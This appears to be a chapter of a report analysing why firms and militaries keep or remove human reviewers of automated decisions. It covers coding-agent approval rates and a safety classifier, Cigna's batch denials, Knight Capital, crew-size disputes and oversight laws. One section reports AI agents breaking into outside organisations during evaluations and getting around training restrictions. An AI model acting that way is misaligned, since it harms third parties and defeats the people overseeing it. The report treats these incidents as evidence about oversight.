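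### Whether the less supervised firm wins

Managers sometimes want to keep a human reviewer even when doing so loses the firm money. They may dislike harming customers, or take pride in careful work. Several writers on AI risk argue that competition will prevent managers from keeping these reviewers.

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, describes a hypothetical case in which companies check AI carefully at first. After months or years in which the AI needs no correction, they remove the checks "in the name of efficiency" and outcompete rivals that keep them. He calls this outcome far from certain. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could lose influence over the economy, culture and the state without machines suddenly seizing power. As part of that argument, they say that companies with strict human oversight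 would probably suffer "a significant competitive disadvantage" and might become unable to compete at all. The paper gives reasons for this, such as AI's faster and better decisions and the ease of copying an AI system, but no measurements.

Competition could push the invented insurer to remove its reviewers. With them, it spends $21 per decision, $5 on the review and $16 on its share of the errors that get through. A rival without reviewers spends $20. Managers with a conscience might accept the extra dollar when profits are comfortable, but not if customers leave for the cheaper rival. Competition can also raise the cost of delay, d. If customers prefer insurers that pay quickly, and d rises from $1 to $3, the insurer will keep its reviewers only if s is above 0.35. Thin profits also leave a firm with fewer assets, so it can pay for less of a large accident.

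But the same calculation favours the careful firm once firms have to pay for more of the harm. If s were 0.3 for both insurers, the one with reviewers would spend $29 per decision and the one without would spend $30. Competition favours the firm with lower costs after paying for errors, which isn't always the firm with less supervision. The predicted disadvantage therefore depends on how much of the harm firms pay for, which can differ between industries and which governments can change.

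Whether a firm gains from removing human reviewers also depends on how good the machines become. *Gradual Disempowerment* considers AI that makes better decisions than people about investments and suppliers. A person reviewing that AI's decisions would catch few errors and might introduce new ones. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of that paper and similar ones, points out that such scenarios assume uninterrupted technological progress. If progress stopped while machines still made expensive mistakes, a firm that had to pay for those mistakes would keep its reviewers.

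However, the review condition covers only the loss from each error. Kulveit and colleagues worry most about a loss of human influence, which could happen even if no single decision were wrong. Every firm in an economy could apply the condition honestly and pay for all the harm it caused, and machines could still end up making nearly all the decisions.

If a company without reviewers has a 5% chance of a ruinous failure each year, it has about a 60% chance of getting through ten years without one. During those years it looks like the better business, and a rival that kept its reviewers may go bankrupt before the failure that would have shown why they were needed.

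A good test of the argument would compare similar firms with different amounts of human review and see which gained customers or profits. The best available studies of AI agents measure how much work people produced and how much of it someone checked, but not whether firms gained customers or profits. The argument also depends on the size of the saving. In the example, the careful insurer's disadvantage is less than 5% of what it spends on deciding claims and paying for errors, which a better reputation might offset.

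### Health-insurance claims denied in seconds

An insurer can profit from some of its errors, whereas the condition assumes that errors cost the firm money. When an insurer wrongly refuses to pay for a treatment, it keeps the money at the patient's expense unless the patient appeals. A careful reviewer costs the insurer her wages plus the claims she stops it from wrongly refusing. For these errors, s in the condition is below zero.

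In 2023 the American news organisation ProPublica reported that the insurer Cigna used software to check some claims for mismatches between treatment and diagnosis. Doctors employed by Cigna then signed off the denials in batches. According to internal documents that ProPublica obtained, the doctors denied more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022 and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That is about 100 hours of work, whereas spending five minutes on each claim would have taken 25,000 hours.

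Cigna disputed the account, saying that the software was simple sorting technology, not AI, and that the reviews took place after patients had been treated. Patients sued, and in March 2025 a federal judge in California allowed part of a case to continue, without finding that Cigna had done anything wrong.

If ProPublica's figures are right, the oversight was nominal, since nobody can read a medical file in 1.2 seconds. Many American states require a doctor's involvement before an insurer refuses a claim on medical grounds, which gives insurers a reason to keep the doctor's signature but not to pay the doctor to read the file. The case is weak evidence about AI agents because the insurer needed only ordinary software and a batch of signatures to refuse claims this way.

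### How often people let coding agents act alone

Programmers were the first to use AI agents in large numbers, so the best measurements of human approval come from them. Most are from Anthropic, which sells the coding agent Claude Code and can see how its customers use it. It also has a commercial interest in showing that people can safely give the agent more freedom.

When Anthropic collected its first figures, Claude Code by default asked for permission before each action, such as running a command, but users could choose to approve everything in advance. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions did this in roughly 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. Over a similar range of experience, the share of the agent's turns that users interrupted rose from 5% to around 9%. At least some experienced users had moved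 from approving each action (being "in the loop") to supervising the agent and stepping in when needed (being "on the loop").

Data from companies that build their own agents on Anthropic's models suggest that people supervise harder tasks less. Some human involvement was visible in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex. Anthropic suggests that approving every step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows. In the review condition, c and d add up with every step. Even so, 73% of all actions appeared to have a person in the loop in some way, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. Claude itself made these classifications, and Anthropic couldn't see what happened inside its customers' systems, so the actual amount of review may have been higher or lower.

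In August 2026 Anthropic made the unsupervised option the default for new Claude Code sessions on most of its individual and team plans. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) explains that a second AI system, a classifier, checks each action and blocks those that are destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own environment. The agent goes back to asking a person after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. Users who want to approve each step have to change the setting.

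One of the company's arguments for the change is that users had been approving 97% of requests. This proves little by itself, since an attentive user would also approve nearly everything if nearly every request was harmless. It is more informative that the same users rejected 39% of the plans the agent showed them before starting work. They apparently did read and object when asked about the direction of the work instead of a single command.

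Anthropic also had a research firm run an experiment that comes close to measuring e directly. It paid 1,053 testers to do coding work with the agent and, partway through, replaced one permission request with a plainly dangerous command. Of these testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after answering 50 or more requests. The classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

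The reviewer at the invented insurer caught 20% of errors, which was better than these testers did. If she caught only 5%, she would prevent $5 of harm per decision, and even for society as a whole, the benefit of her reviews would only equal their cost.

Using the testers as well as the classifier would have added almost nothing. The classifier missed 116 of the dangerous commands and the testers caught six of those, so using both would have stopped 943 commands instead of 937. This small gain is a better argument for removing human approval than the savings in wages, because it would apply even to a firm that paid for all the harm.

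Real reviewers might do better than the testers, who worked in an environment built for the study, had no code of their own to lose, and may have clicked more carelessly than an engineer responsible for a live system. The testers also saw one request at a time, which is the form of review people do worst, judging by Anthropic's own figures. Catalini and colleagues warn that using AI to check AI can produce false confidence, because the two may share the same blind spots. Copies of a classifier also all miss the same things, as copies of a weapon's software would. The classifier at first missed 12% of attacks by Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, and 7% after Anthropic had strengthened it.

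Evidence from real use is harder to interpret because users in both of the following comparisons chose their own mode. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, Anthropic found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. It also reports that business customers who used auto mode delivered about 25% more finished code changes, which is the closest thing to a measurement of d. Those who chose auto mode may have been more productive anyway, or may have done different work.

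Sometimes engineers, rather than the firm, decide to remove the approval. Every request annoys the engineer, but her employer suffers most of the damage if she approves a bad one. By June 2026, a quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skipped permission requests. Gusto, one of the companies that Anthropic describes, adopted auto mode because its engineers were so tired of the requests that they were turning to the mode that skipped them. Its engineers had already stopped doing much of the careful review, so Gusto wasn't giving it up to save money.

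### Code review at a company that doubled its output

Approving an agent's commands is one human decision in software development. Another comes later, when a colleague reviews a finished change, submitted as a pull request, before it becomes part of the product. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized business software company from January 2024 to April 2026. The company supplied its records to the researchers, who were mostly at Carnegie Mellon and Stanford, but took no part in the analysis.

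In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The company reached it in ten months. Active developers submitted an average of 44.3 pull requests a month in April 2026, up from 21.2 in early 2025. He and colleagues compared developers with their own earlier records and with coworkers in the same month, and they attribute a 1.46-fold increase to the AI tools. They are more confident that the tools increased the number of pull requests than they are about the size of the increase. The changes also got larger, so developers had not simply split their work into smaller pieces.

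The total number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, because the company also had more developers. The number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times its earlier level.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Human approval without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
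| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

People at this company reviewed well over twice as many changes as before, but the number of changes that no person reviewed rose roughly ninefold. Most of the additional human reviews were approvals without comment.

The company set a target for output but none for review, and AI made writing code so much faster that reviewers could not keep up. Changes written with AI took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to approval than other changes by the same author, and some of that extra time was due to delay. By late in the period, human review had become the bottleneck, as a manager's signature does when an insurer automates the preparation of claims. The company then began to send some changes through AI review and automatic approval, though it does not seem to have started with a decision to remove reviewers.

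This setting was unusually favourable to AI, with unlimited access to the tools and many new projects, so other firms may have changed less. Broader studies point in a similar direction, with exceptions. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers the code of 224 organisations that develop AI or run notable AI projects. Someone other than the author formally reviewed about 80% of pull requests that showed no sign of AI, and the rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for those written with AI. By June 2026, review comments per thousand lines had also fallen, to 36% of their early 2024 level for changes written with AI and to 46% for other changes. The drop for other changes suggests that reviewers were short of time in general, not just less careful with AI's work.

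In open-source projects, *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests written by a person together with AI were closed without any explicit review. But *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that pull requests from four of the five agents it studied drew more comments on average than those from people. At the software company, too, changes written with AI received about 9% more human comments than comparable ones. So reviewers don't simply approve AI's work without scrutiny, and review fell at the company more because of the volume of changes than because of indifference.

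Automated review helps with the volume of code changes but may not eliminate the overload. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) surveyed and interviewed developers, and the interviews suggest that they use AI to review code because they have too many changes to read. The results do not support the claim that AI review eliminates this overload.

It is uncertain whether the company lost anything by reviewing less. He and colleagues found that the share of changes later reversed did not rise, and that programmers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. One explanation is that many of the missing reviews had been silent one-minute approvals, which may catch little whether or not AI wrote the code, so a firm that stops paying for them gives up little. The other explanation is that the damage appears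 later or elsewhere. Counts of reversals and quick fixes include only the problems that a company's own engineers notice within weeks. They would not include a security flaw that an attacker finds two years later in a product that other businesses depend on, and the product's customers would bear much of the cost of that flaw.

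## What makes firms keep or restore human decisions

Some firms keep a person in a decision despite the cost, and a few have put people back after an expensive failure. Under the review condition, a firm keeps its reviewer if s × e × p × L is greater than c + d. Each reason to keep her must therefore change one of these terms or make removing her expensive.

| Reason | Effect on the firm's choice |
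|---|---|
| Liability | Raises s, because the firm pays for more of the damage |
| Customers' trust | Raises s, because customers who lose confidence take their business elsewhere |
| The firm's own losses | s is already close to 1, and a failure makes managers raise their estimates of p and L |
| Regulation | Raises s through fines, or takes the choice away from the firm |
| Labour agreements | Add the cost of a strike or a broken contract to the cost of removing her |

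A fairly small increase in the share of damage a firm pays for can be enough to make it keep human reviewers. The hypothetical insurer paid for a fifth of the damage from its errors, and would have kept its reviewers if it had paid for more than a quarter.

### Liability and customers' trust

In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after its website's chatbot gave him wrong information about discounts for bereaved travellers. The tribunal rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The case, *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, makes it harder for firms to deny responsibility for what their software tells people. But the award was only about 800 Canadian dollars, and few people will go to a tribunal for that. If one in fifty wronged passengers claims compensation, the airline pays for only 2% of the damage.

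Liability also gives firms no reason to prefer people to machines. An airline that has to pay for its chatbot's errors will choose the cheapest way to prevent them, which may be having an employee check the answers, buying a better chatbot, or making the chatbot quote the official policy word for word.

Customers can punish a firm for automating too much without going to court. Klarna, a Swedish payments company, announced in 2024 that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer service agents. A year later its chief executive said that too much attention to cost had lowered the quality of the service, and the company began hiring people so that customers could always reach a human. This restored human labour more than human authority over decisions.

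The risk of losing customers makes firms keep or restore human decisions only if customers notice bad decisions and can leave. A shopper who gets a useless answer can go to another shop the same day. An American patient whose insurer wrongly refuses to cover a treatment often can't easily switch, because her employer chose the insurer. She may also never learn how little time a doctor spent on her file.

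### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Firms should be most careful when their errors mainly hurt themselves. Knight Capital, a broker that accounted for about a tenth of trading in American shares, lost more than $460 million on 1 August 2012 after a mistake that a second technician could have caught. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the regulator of American stock markets, gives the sequence:

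1. In 2003 Knight stopped using a trading function called Power Peg but left the code on its servers. The function split large orders into small ones, and a counter told it to stop once it had traded enough shares. In 2005 Knight moved the counter and did not test whether Power Peg still worked.
2. In late July 2012 Knight installed new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme that would start on 1 August. The new code reused the signal that had once switched on Power Peg. A technician updated seven of the eight servers and missed the last one. Knight had no rule that a second technician must check, and nobody did.
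3. Before the market opened on 1 August, an internal system sent staff 97 emails with the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and nobody acted on them.
4. After the market opened, the eighth server sent out small orders without stopping. From 212 customer orders, Knight made 4 million trades in about 45 minutes.
5. Senior staff saw a very large position building up in an account with a $2 million limit. Their monitoring screen relied on a person to notice, did not display the limit, and could not stop the orders.
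6. Engineers looked for the fault while the system went on trading. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers that worked, which set off Power Peg on those servers too.

The system made roughly 1,500 trades a second, so nobody could have approved each one. Knight lacked a person to check the new code before it went live and clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. A check costing $500 in wages would have been worth paying for if it reduced the chance of such a loss by slightly more than one in a million.

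Knight went without the check even though its own money was at stake. A high s only helps if managers believe that p × L is large, and it is easy to underestimate the chance of a failure that hasn't happened yet. Knight had a warning in October 2011, when it mistakenly used test data in live trading and lost nearly $7.5 million, but it fixed that system without asking whether others could fail in a similar way.

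The SEC had anticipated this kind of failure. Its market access rule, adopted in November 2010, requires brokers to have controls that block orders before they reach the market if they exceed preset financial limits or look like errors or duplicates. Brokers must review these controls regularly, and the chief executive must certify them every year. Knight agreed to pay $12 million in the first case under the rule, according to the SEC (2013). That was less than 3% of what it had already lost, so the fine gave Knight little extra reason to be careful. The rule matters more for brokers that have not yet had a disaster and might otherwise add controls only after one.

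The rule has people set the limits, makes a senior person accountable for them, and leaves machines to block trades that exceed them. It does not require a person to approve trades. Knight's staff were formally on the loop that morning, but their supervision helped little.

### Amazon's extra approvals

Amazon's retail website had four serious outages in one week in early March 2026, including one that kept shoppers from checking out for six hours. *Proceed with caution* (Rogelberg, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that senior engineers would have to approve AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level colleagues. If true, this would be a clear case of a firm restoring human approval because of AI, but Amazon said reports of new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools were false. It said that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool, whose inaccurate advice an engineer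 had followed, and that none involved AI-written code.

Business Insider obtained internal documents describing a broader measure. According to NDTV's summary of its report, Amazon announced a 90-day "code safety reset" for about 335 critical systems, during which two people had to review each change. Dave Treadwell, a senior vice president, called this "controlled friction". In the review condition, this means deliberately accepting a higher d. The measure is compatible with Amazon's denial if it applied to every change, whether or not an engineer had used AI.

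The same documents suggest that AI was not the main problem. Amazon lost 120,000 orders in an outage on 2 March that its AI assistant helped to cause. It lost 6.3 million orders in another on 5 March, after someone made a change without formal approval, so the second outage gave Amazon its strongest reason to insist on approvals.

Amazon has confirmed a smaller case. After a brief outage at its cloud business in December 2025, it added a human check by making peer review mandatory for access to live systems. The Financial Times blamed the outage on an AI tool, while Amazon blamed permissions that a person had set up wrongly.

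These checks may not last. Treadwell promised "more durable solutions", including AI-based safeguards, so Amazon apparently saw the extra reviewers as a stopgap. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) notes that Amazon had laid off about 30,000 corporate workers since October. If the internal documents are accurate, the company was cutting staff while requiring more human decisions.

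### Pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an evaluation. At the end of that month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during evaluations that had been set up wrongly.

OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their own work. Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) cover OpenAI's first pauses, and the Associated Press reported a second round in September. Anthropic described its pauses in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

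| Company | What it stopped | How long, and what resumed |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summer | Reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, to prepare its latest models for release | Two weeks |
| OpenAI, summer | Its largest planned run of such training | On hold until 28 August, when OpenAI restarted it |
| Anthropic, summer | Higher-risk training environments, and cyber evaluations with outside access | Several weeks for the training environments |
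| OpenAI, September | Other training, evaluation and use of tools by its most capable models | Until OpenAI is confident that it has additional safeguards; no public sign of a restart by early October |

Press Trust of India attributed the September pause to an agent that got around restrictions during training, while the Associated Press linked it to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. Reuters reported that OpenAI also shelved the October release of a new model that had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

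These pauses are good evidence that competition sometimes lets a firm slow down. A pause costs far more than adding an approver, and both companies accepted the delay while racing competitors. The damage also fell on outsiders, for which firms often pay little, but these victims were organisations that could investigate a break-in and publicise it. Hugging Face disclosed the attack four days before OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out. OpenAI and Anthropic also sell agents to businesses that must trust them with their systems, so s was probably much higher than for an insurer that wrongs scattered patients.

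The pauses are weaker evidence that such restraint lasts. Each company decided when it was safe to resume, without needing approval from an auditor or licensing authority. About three weeks after OpenAI restarted its largest run, another agent got around its restrictions, so whatever the company had changed by then was not enough.

### Cockpit crews and train crews

Unions can make removing people expensive by threatening to strike or by pressing governments for rules. Aviation and railways have both had decades of disputes over how many people should be at the controls.

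Many early jet airliners carried a captain, a copilot and a flight engineer. Regulators had certified the Boeing 737 for a crew of two when it entered service in the late 1960s, but some 737s flew with three. *Aviation's Safeguard*, published by ALPA, the main American pilots' union, attributes this partly to the union's own policy. In 1981 the union objected to two-person crews on a new airliner, the DC-9-80. The Christian Science Monitor's *For the record (4)* reports that President Reagan appointed a task force after an agreement with ALPA averted a walkout.

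ALPA and the flight engineers' union wanted a third crew member. They argued that another person keeping watch could help avoid collisions, that automated systems were less reliable than manufacturers claimed, and that the tests had not measured mental workload or used ordinary airline pilots. Manufacturers, airlines and some other pilots replied that two well-trained people could cope, and that a third with little to do might get bored and distract them. McLucas, Drinkwater and Leaf (1981) concluded in *Report of the President's Task Force on Aircraft Crew Complement* that a crew of two was safe and that safety did not justify adding a third.

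Aircraft with two-person crews had been flying since the mid-1960s, and by 1980 they made about 42% of scheduled passenger departures in the United States. American scheduled airlines had no fatal passenger accidents that year with either two- or three-person crews, which was reassuring about two-person crews but could not show which crew size was safer.

McLucas and colleagues thought that both sides sincerely cared about safety and that it was also in their interest. Unnecessary crew members could ruin an airline and put its pilots out of work, while crashes would frighten passengers away and might kill the executives' own families. McLucas and colleagues also noticed that pilots tended to trust whichever crew size they were used to, which is a reason to be cautious about expert opinion on either side.

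Aircraft manufacturers next proposed to the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) that one pilot stay at the controls during the cruise while the other slept, so that long flights would need fewer pilots. EASA commissioned a study from Dutch and German aerospace researchers, who surveyed pilots and tested crews in flight simulators.

Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025) report in *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* that when an emergency cut the rest period short, crews had trouble working as a team again. The sleeping pilot had just woken up and had missed a long stretch of the flight. Earlier research suggests that grogginess after sleep can last up to 35 minutes, although one simulator experiment found no effect on the crew's performance. The researchers could not estimate how well the systems meant to help would work, because manufacturers had not given them the details.

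EASA concluded that an equivalent level of safety "cannot be sufficiently demonstrated" with current cockpits (quoted in AIN, *EASA Pauses Its Single Pilot Operations Research*, 2025). Months earlier, EASA had postponed its decision on reduced crews from 2027 to 2030 (Goytia, *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030*, 2025). It has since moved parts of the project to work on "Smart Cockpits", though ALPA's *RCO Update* (2025) warns that the pressure for smaller crews continues.

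American freight trains usually have an engineer, who drives, and a conductor, and many union contracts require both. Railway companies wanted the option of running some trains with one person, and the unions asked the federal government to forbid it. In July 2013, an oil train rolled away after its only crew member had parked it for the night. It exploded in the Canadian town of Lac-Mégantic and killed 47 people, which made the unions' case more urgent. But Canadian investigators could not conclude that a second crew member would have prevented the accident.

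In 2016 the Federal Railroad Administration proposed requiring two people on most trains, while admitting that it had no reliable statistics on whether one-person crews were less safe. It withdrew the proposal in 2019 under a new administration, and a federal appeals court threw out the withdrawal in 2021. In 2024, under another administration, the agency issued a rule requiring two people on most trains. Politics seems to have changed the outcome more than new evidence did.

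The burden of proof also differed between the two industries. EASA's existing rules required two pilots, so manufacturers had to show that flying with one would be as safe. The railway regulator was trying to introduce a national requirement, so it had to justify the change. The lack of evidence therefore helped keep the second pilot in Europe, but made it easier to challenge the requirement for a second person on American trains.

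### Laws on automated decisions

Few workers or customers have a union that can halt a firm's operations, as airline unions can, so some governments require firms to involve a person in decisions about them. Article 22 of the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a solely automated decision with legal or similarly serious effects. It allows exceptions if the decision is necessary for a contract, if a law permits it, or if the person explicitly consents. When the exception is based on a contract or consent, the firm must still let people ask for human intervention and contest the result.

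A lender that relies on the contract exception can let software decide every application and pay reviewers only for the cases that applicants contest. This is much cheaper than reviewing everything and may catch many of the errors that applicants notice, but it does little for those who assume the software was right. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice made Article 22 harder for firms to avoid. It held, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if lenders rely on it heavily.

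Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires makers of high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, reject its output, stop it, and stay alert to automation bias. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), in the National Law Review, reports that the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others.

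California's No Robo Bosses Act (SB 947) is more specific about what the person must do. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027. Employers may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss a worker. If they rely primarily on one, a person must corroborate the decision with supporting information, such as personnel files or witness interviews. The National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace* explains that the employer may not use the system's output if the reviewer cannot corroborate it or finds it inaccurate.

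The California Federation of Labor Unions sponsored the bill, and the state's Chamber of Commerce opposed it because of compliance costs and potential penalties, according to Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026). In 2025, Newsom had vetoed a much broader version that also covered decisions such as hiring and promotion. He complained that it put "unfocused notification requirements" on businesses that used even harmless tools, according to HR Dive.

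The penalties may be too small to change much. CDF Labor Law's *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026) puts the civil penalty for a violation at $500. If a proper review costs $120 for two hours of a manager's time, the fine alone makes it worthwhile only if the employer expects to be caught in about one case in four. However, the Labor Commissioner can also order the employer to reinstate the worker, which may cost far more. Certain union contracts may also waive the law in return for other protections.

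### A person to take the blame

A firm may keep a person involved in a decision so that there is someone to blame when it goes wrong. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares such a person to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. The nearest human operator takes the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

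In 2018 one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a woman who was crossing a road in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver was supposed to take over if the software failed, but she had been looking at her phone. Uber had earlier cut the crew of its test cars from two people to one, so nobody was there to notice that she wasn't watching. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against the company, and the driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment. She was clearly at fault, but Uber had given her the job of watching a machine for hours in case it made a rare mistake, which people do badly.

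The review condition counts only the errors that a reviewer catches, so it leaves out this use of a person. The invented insurer's errors cause $100 of harm per decision, so each percentage point of s costs it $1. Suppose it pays an employee ten cents to sign each decision without reading it. She catches no errors, but if her signature makes regulators and customers slightly more forgiving and s falls from 0.20 to 0.19, the insurer gains 90 cents per decision. A careful reviewer would have cost $5. This works less well in lawsuits for damages, because employers usually have to pay for their employees' mistakes too.

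In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 such policies. He argues that people are mostly unable to do the oversight these policies expect of them, and that the promise of oversight makes it easier for governments to adopt flawed algorithms. He would require an agency to show, before using an algorithm, that it is suitable and that any proposed human oversight works. Green writes about governments, but a firm could use a human signature to reassure its customers in the same way.

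Experiments support his doubts about human reviewers. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students monitor instruments in a simulated flight. Students without a computer aid noticed 97% of certain events, while those with a usually reliable aid noticed only 59% of the same events when the aid didn't report them. Professionals make similar mistakes. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The radiologists classified about 80% of the scans correctly when the suggestion was right. When it was wrong, accuracy fell to about 20% for the least experienced and about 45% even for the most experienced.

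### How review could be real

Despite these results, review may still be useful, because firms can change the conditions in which reviewers work. For example, they can give reviewers evidence that doesn't come from the machine. California's requirement to corroborate a dismissal does this, at least on paper. A manager who sees only the software's score has nothing to compare it with, but one who also reads the personnel file and talks to a witness may find that a worker the software flagged for low output had been on sick leave.

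Workload matters too, since the testers in Anthropic's experiment got worse as they handled more requests. Limiting decisions per shift might prevent some of that decline, though even fresh testers missed most of the dangerous commands. Reviewers also need the power to refuse, and a reviewer whose bonus depends on how many claims she clears will learn not to ask questions, even if asking them is part of her job.

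A firm can test whether its human reviewers catch errors by planting some in their work. Airport security services do this by projecting images of fake weapons onto scans of real luggage and recording whether the screener notices. An insurer could mix fabricated claims into each day's work, measure how many the reviewers catch, and keep reviewers only where they catch enough to be worth their cost.

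Better review can save a firm more than it costs. Suppose the invented insurer doubles the cost of each review from $5 to $10, and the reviewer uses the extra time to catch 60% of errors instead of 20%. She then prevents $60 of harm per decision. The insurer would have paid for only a fifth of that harm, so each $10 review saves it $12, and it would keep her even if no law required it. This assumes that more time makes reviewers much more accurate, which is uncertain for a difficult task and false if they cannot get independent evidence.

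Military approval has the same weaknesses. The tactical director in the F-18 shootdown is a good example of a moral crumple zone, because an Army board wanted to reprimand the director even though the Army had taught its crews to trust the system. Command responsibility should help move blame upwards, but it often will not reach the people who designed a bad approval process, and an honest mistake is usually not a crime.

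Some military decisions meet the conditions for real review. The American officers who received false warnings in 1979 and 1980 had a single alarm to judge and independent sensors to check it against. The officer described in The Cove has only ninety seconds and an AI model that is hard to question. A planner who must help clear a thousand targets in a day may have little more chance to disagree than an insurance reviewer with a full queue.

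## Whether culture or circumstances explain the difference

Officers and managers have different motives, but they also make different decisions. Almost anyone in a general's position might refuse to let a machine launch missiles, and almost anyone in a manager's position might let software pay a dental bill. Comparing different decisions within one kind of institution, and similar decisions across institutions, could show whether the motives or the decisions matter more. If motives matter most, we would expect armed forces to keep people even in trivial decisions and firms to remove them even from dangerous ones.

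### Dangerous decisions and routine ones

| | Rare and catastrophic | Frequent and individually small |
|---|---|---|
| **Military** | Nuclear launch: a person gives the order | Administration: software calculates and pays wages, and no officer approves each payslip |
| **Commercial** | Nuclear power plant: licensed operators run the reactor, which can shut itself down | Claims handling: software decides many claims, and people review some |

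Nuclear launch fits either explanation, because a commander who values control would keep a person in the decision, and so would anyone afraid of nuclear war. The other three cells are more informative.

Armed forces readily automate routine work. A soldier's pay depends on rank, length of service and posting, and software can calculate it without a commander's input. In 2025 the Pentagon hired several AI developers, partly to give officers chatbots as administrative assistants. Getto (2026) notes in *The Charge of the Silicon Brigade* that many officers were already using such tools informally. The chatbots only save labour, but payroll software also takes over decisions, so command culture evidently doesn't require a person in every decision.

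Nuclear power plants show that a business can keep people in charge of a dangerous machine for decades. American law requires a licensed operator at the controls whenever a reactor is running. The reactor also shuts itself down when a measurement such as pressure leaves its safe range, because waiting for a person would be more dangerous. Human control has not always made reactors safer. At Three Mile Island in 1979, misleading instruments led operators to cut back the emergency cooling water that the automatic system had turned on, and part of the core melted.

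It is hard to tell whether the owners would keep these operators if the law did not require them. American law limits what an owner must pay for an accident, which lowers s, the share of the harm that the firm pays for. But an accident can also destroy the reactor, and a large reactor produces roughly a million dollars' worth of electricity a day. The wages saved by removing a few operators are small compared with that loss.

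Claims handling belongs in the table's right-hand column only if "small" means small for the insurer. For a patient, being unable to get cancer treatment is a catastrophe. Judged by the patient's loss, some of the denials that Cigna's doctors reportedly signed in about a second belong in the left-hand column, where we would expect careful human review. The firm's motives do matter here, because the insurer makes the decision and the patient bears the loss.

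The kind of decision predicts the role of people better than the kind of institution does. Four chosen examples cannot prove this, and in both left-hand cells of the table, outsiders helped keep people in the decision. The table also leaves out decisions that are both frequent and grave, such as approving a thousand targets in a day, where military practice is most in doubt.

### The review condition applied to weapons

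A firm that cares only about money keeps a reviewer if s × e × p × L is greater than c + d. This condition doesn't include culture, so we can use it to test how much of military practice follows from costs and risks alone. The figures below are again invented.

Suppose a country employs 1,000 people solely to keep humans in the decision to launch nuclear weapons, at a cost of $200 million a year. A mistaken launch would do $100 trillion of damage, roughly what the world economy produces in a year. Employing these people is worth the cost if they prevent one mistaken launch in 500,000 years. Even if the government ignores nine-tenths of the damage because it falls on other countries, they need to prevent only one in 50,000 years, so no realistic saving on labour could justify removing them.

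The harm from delay, d, varies more. A submarine the enemy cannot find can wait for hours, but a missile in a silo may be destroyed within minutes. The condition therefore predicts that leaders will loosen control when they fear that a first strike could kill them before they give an order, or destroy their weapons. Eisenhower's predelegation and the Soviet Perimeter system both fit this prediction.

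In missile defence, the main drawback of requiring an officer's approval is delay. Suppose that waiting for approval makes an incoming missile 20 percentage points more likely to hit a ship, and that a hit costs $2 billion. Waiting then costs an average of $400 million whenever the missile is real. Suppose also that shooting down a friendly aircraft costs $500 million, counting the lives lost, and that the officer would prevent 80% of such mistakes. Approval then saves an average of $400 million whenever the target is friendly. Since the two amounts are equal, approval is worthwhile only if more than half of the objects the system targets are friendly.

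A captain should insist on approving each shot in peacetime, when nearly all the shots an automatic system would take would be mistakes, and switch to automatic in a battle on the open ocean, when hardly any would be. Navies do roughly this, and circumstances can explain it without assuming that the military especially values human judgment.

The condition also explains why armed forces have more reason to protect their own people than foreign civilians, because s is lower when the victims are foreign.

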